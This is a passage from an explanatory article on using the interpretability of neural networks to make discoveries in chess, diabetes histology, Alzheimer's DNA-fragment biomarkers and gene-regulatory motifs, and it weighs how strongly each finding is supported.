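The novelty filter detects ideas that are missing from human games, but players may also know an idea and avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. The grandmasters did describe some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural". Schut and colleagues say that the individual elements are often familiar but their combination seems new. They also admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters may therefore have learned something that nobody can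 yet put into words.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which is fair. It shows that experts can get better at finding a superhuman program's moves by studying examples chosen from its activations. It doesn't show that they learned these particular concepts or went on to win more games.

### From the model to the world

Anyone can check a chess idea by playing it out. A pattern inside a scientific model is harder to check because the model learns from a limited set of measurements, and the pattern could reflect the model, the measurements or the world. A researcher who reports a discovery has to support several separate claims.

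| Claim | Why it could be false | A test |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses this pattern | The explanation misdescribes the model | Change the pattern in the input and rerun the model |
| The pattern is in the data | The model memorised quirks of a few training examples | Measure the pattern directly in examples held back from training |
| The pattern holds in the world | The sample was unusual, or the measurements were faulty | Measure it again in a new sample collected by someone else |
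| The pattern is a cause | A third factor produces both, or the effect runs the other way | Change the supposed cause and see what happens |

Klein and colleagues' diabetes study supports the claims about the model and the data better than those about the world. The study used tissue from 100 people who had had pancreatic surgery, 35 of whom had type 2 diabetes. The best network reached an AUC of 0.956 on 25 donors held back from training. Heatmaps showed that the networks relied on islets (the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones), fat cells and connective tissue.

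A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. Klein and colleagues therefore measured the size, number and spacing of tissue structures directly. In donors with diabetes, the islets were smaller and closer to fat cells, and there was more connective tissue. After adjustment for age, sex, body mass index and other pancreatic disease, the difference in islet size was no longer significant, but the other two differences remained.

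These measurements came from the same 100 donors, so they are not an independent test. The statistical analysis also treated six images from each donor as separate observations, with no term for the donor, which can make chance differences look significant. With a second staining method, which gave only one set of measurements per donor, none of the tissue traits was significantly associated with having diabetes. Klein and colleagues attribute this to the method's lower sensitivity. That may be right, but the finding still needs confirmation in other people.

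Even a confirmed association would not establish the cause. Fat cells might impair nearby islets, diabetes might change the tissue, or a third factor might do both. Fat clusters were larger in donors who had had diabetes for longer, which fits more than one of these explanations.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* went further by testing a pattern on people from another study. It examined Pleiades, a model trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it (*Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*). Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and researchers had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments in a group of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

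Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features. Nine features accounted for most of the model's ability to detect Alzheimer's, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the fragments. This was unexpected, because earlier research had linked the disease to the chemical marks and not to fragment length.

The researchers then set Pleiades aside and built a much simpler model, a logistic regression with 11 measures of fragment length. They tested it on 25 people from a separate study who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. The simple model distinguished people with Alzheimer's with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar model based on the chemical marks. If the result holds up, it no longer matters whether the explanation of Pleiades was faithful, because the explanation's role was to suggest what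 to measure.

With only 25 people, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95. The interval for the chemical marks runs from 0.29 to 0.79, so the test can't establish that fragment length is the better signal. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* gives the hypothesis some support. It covers 1,446 people and reports that DNA fragment patterns, of which length is only one, detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645.

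The same research found that fragment patterns also change with age and with vascular and inflammatory diseases. This could produce a misleading association if the Alzheimer's patients were older or had more of these diseases. Sample handling could also produce one, for example if a clinic stored patients' blood for longer than other people's. Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability shows what drives a model's predictions, not whether it reflects "underlying disease biology or artifacts of data collection".

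How much this matters depends on the use. A blood test only needs a signal that reliably accompanies the disease in the people who will take the test, but a drug that changed how DNA breaks up would help only if the fragments, or the process that produces them, contributed to the disease.

### Editing the DNA

In genetics, researchers can sometimes test a cause directly. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* (Weilert, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) studies how mouse stem cells open up tightly packed stretches of DNA so that nearby genes can become active. Certain proteins start this process by binding to short DNA sequences called motifs. Many motifs match the protein's preferred sequence poorly. These weak motifs are hard to find because similar sequences occur throughout the genome by chance.

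The researchers trained a neural network to predict how open each region of DNA is from its sequence. They used a version of SHAP to find which letters mattered to each prediction, and grouped these letters into motifs. A separate experiment, whose measurements were not used to train the network, had recorded where the proteins bind. It showed binding at the great majority of the motifs, including weak ones. An ordinary search for similar sequences produced many more candidates, but even the 5,000 best matches among those the network had not identified showed almost no binding.

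Weilert and colleagues then ran the network on altered sequences. They inserted each motif into random DNA to estimate its effect alone, and disrupted it in its natural position to estimate its effect among its neighbours. For one important type of motif, the strong versions had about 35% more effect in their natural position than alone, while the weak versions had about 300% more. The increase tended to be largest near a strong motif. These results suggested that weak motifs matter because they cooperate with their neighbours.

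So far, the evidence for cooperation had come from the network's predictions, and random DNA is unlike the sequences the network was trained on. The researchers therefore used the gene-editing tool CRISPR in living cells to change two letters of a weak motif next to a strong one. The weak motif differed from the preferred sequence in five of its 15 letters. The network predicted that the edit would make the surrounding DNA less open, and it did, although the size and shape of the change differed slightly from the prediction.

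Because the researchers changed the motif themselves, a hidden third factor is a much less likely explanation than in the diabetes and Alzheimer's studies. The edit shows that the weak motif contributes, but not that it needs its neighbour. A direct test of cooperation would compare the intact DNA with versions lacking one motif, the other, or both. If the motifs cooperate, losing both reduces openness by less than the sum of the two separate losses, because losing either one already removes the benefit of having both. In another region, Weilert and colleagues separately edited two copies of a motif, one closer to its neighbours than the other. They concluded that identical sequences have different effects depending on which motifs are nearby.

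Editing is slow, so the researchers could test only a few places in one type of cell. The claim that the pattern is widespread still depends on the network. *Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics* recommends reporter assays, which measure the activity of many DNA sequences at once. It also suggests using a trained model to design new regulatory sequences. If these worked in cells as predicted, the model's rules would have to hold beyond the DNA it was trained on.
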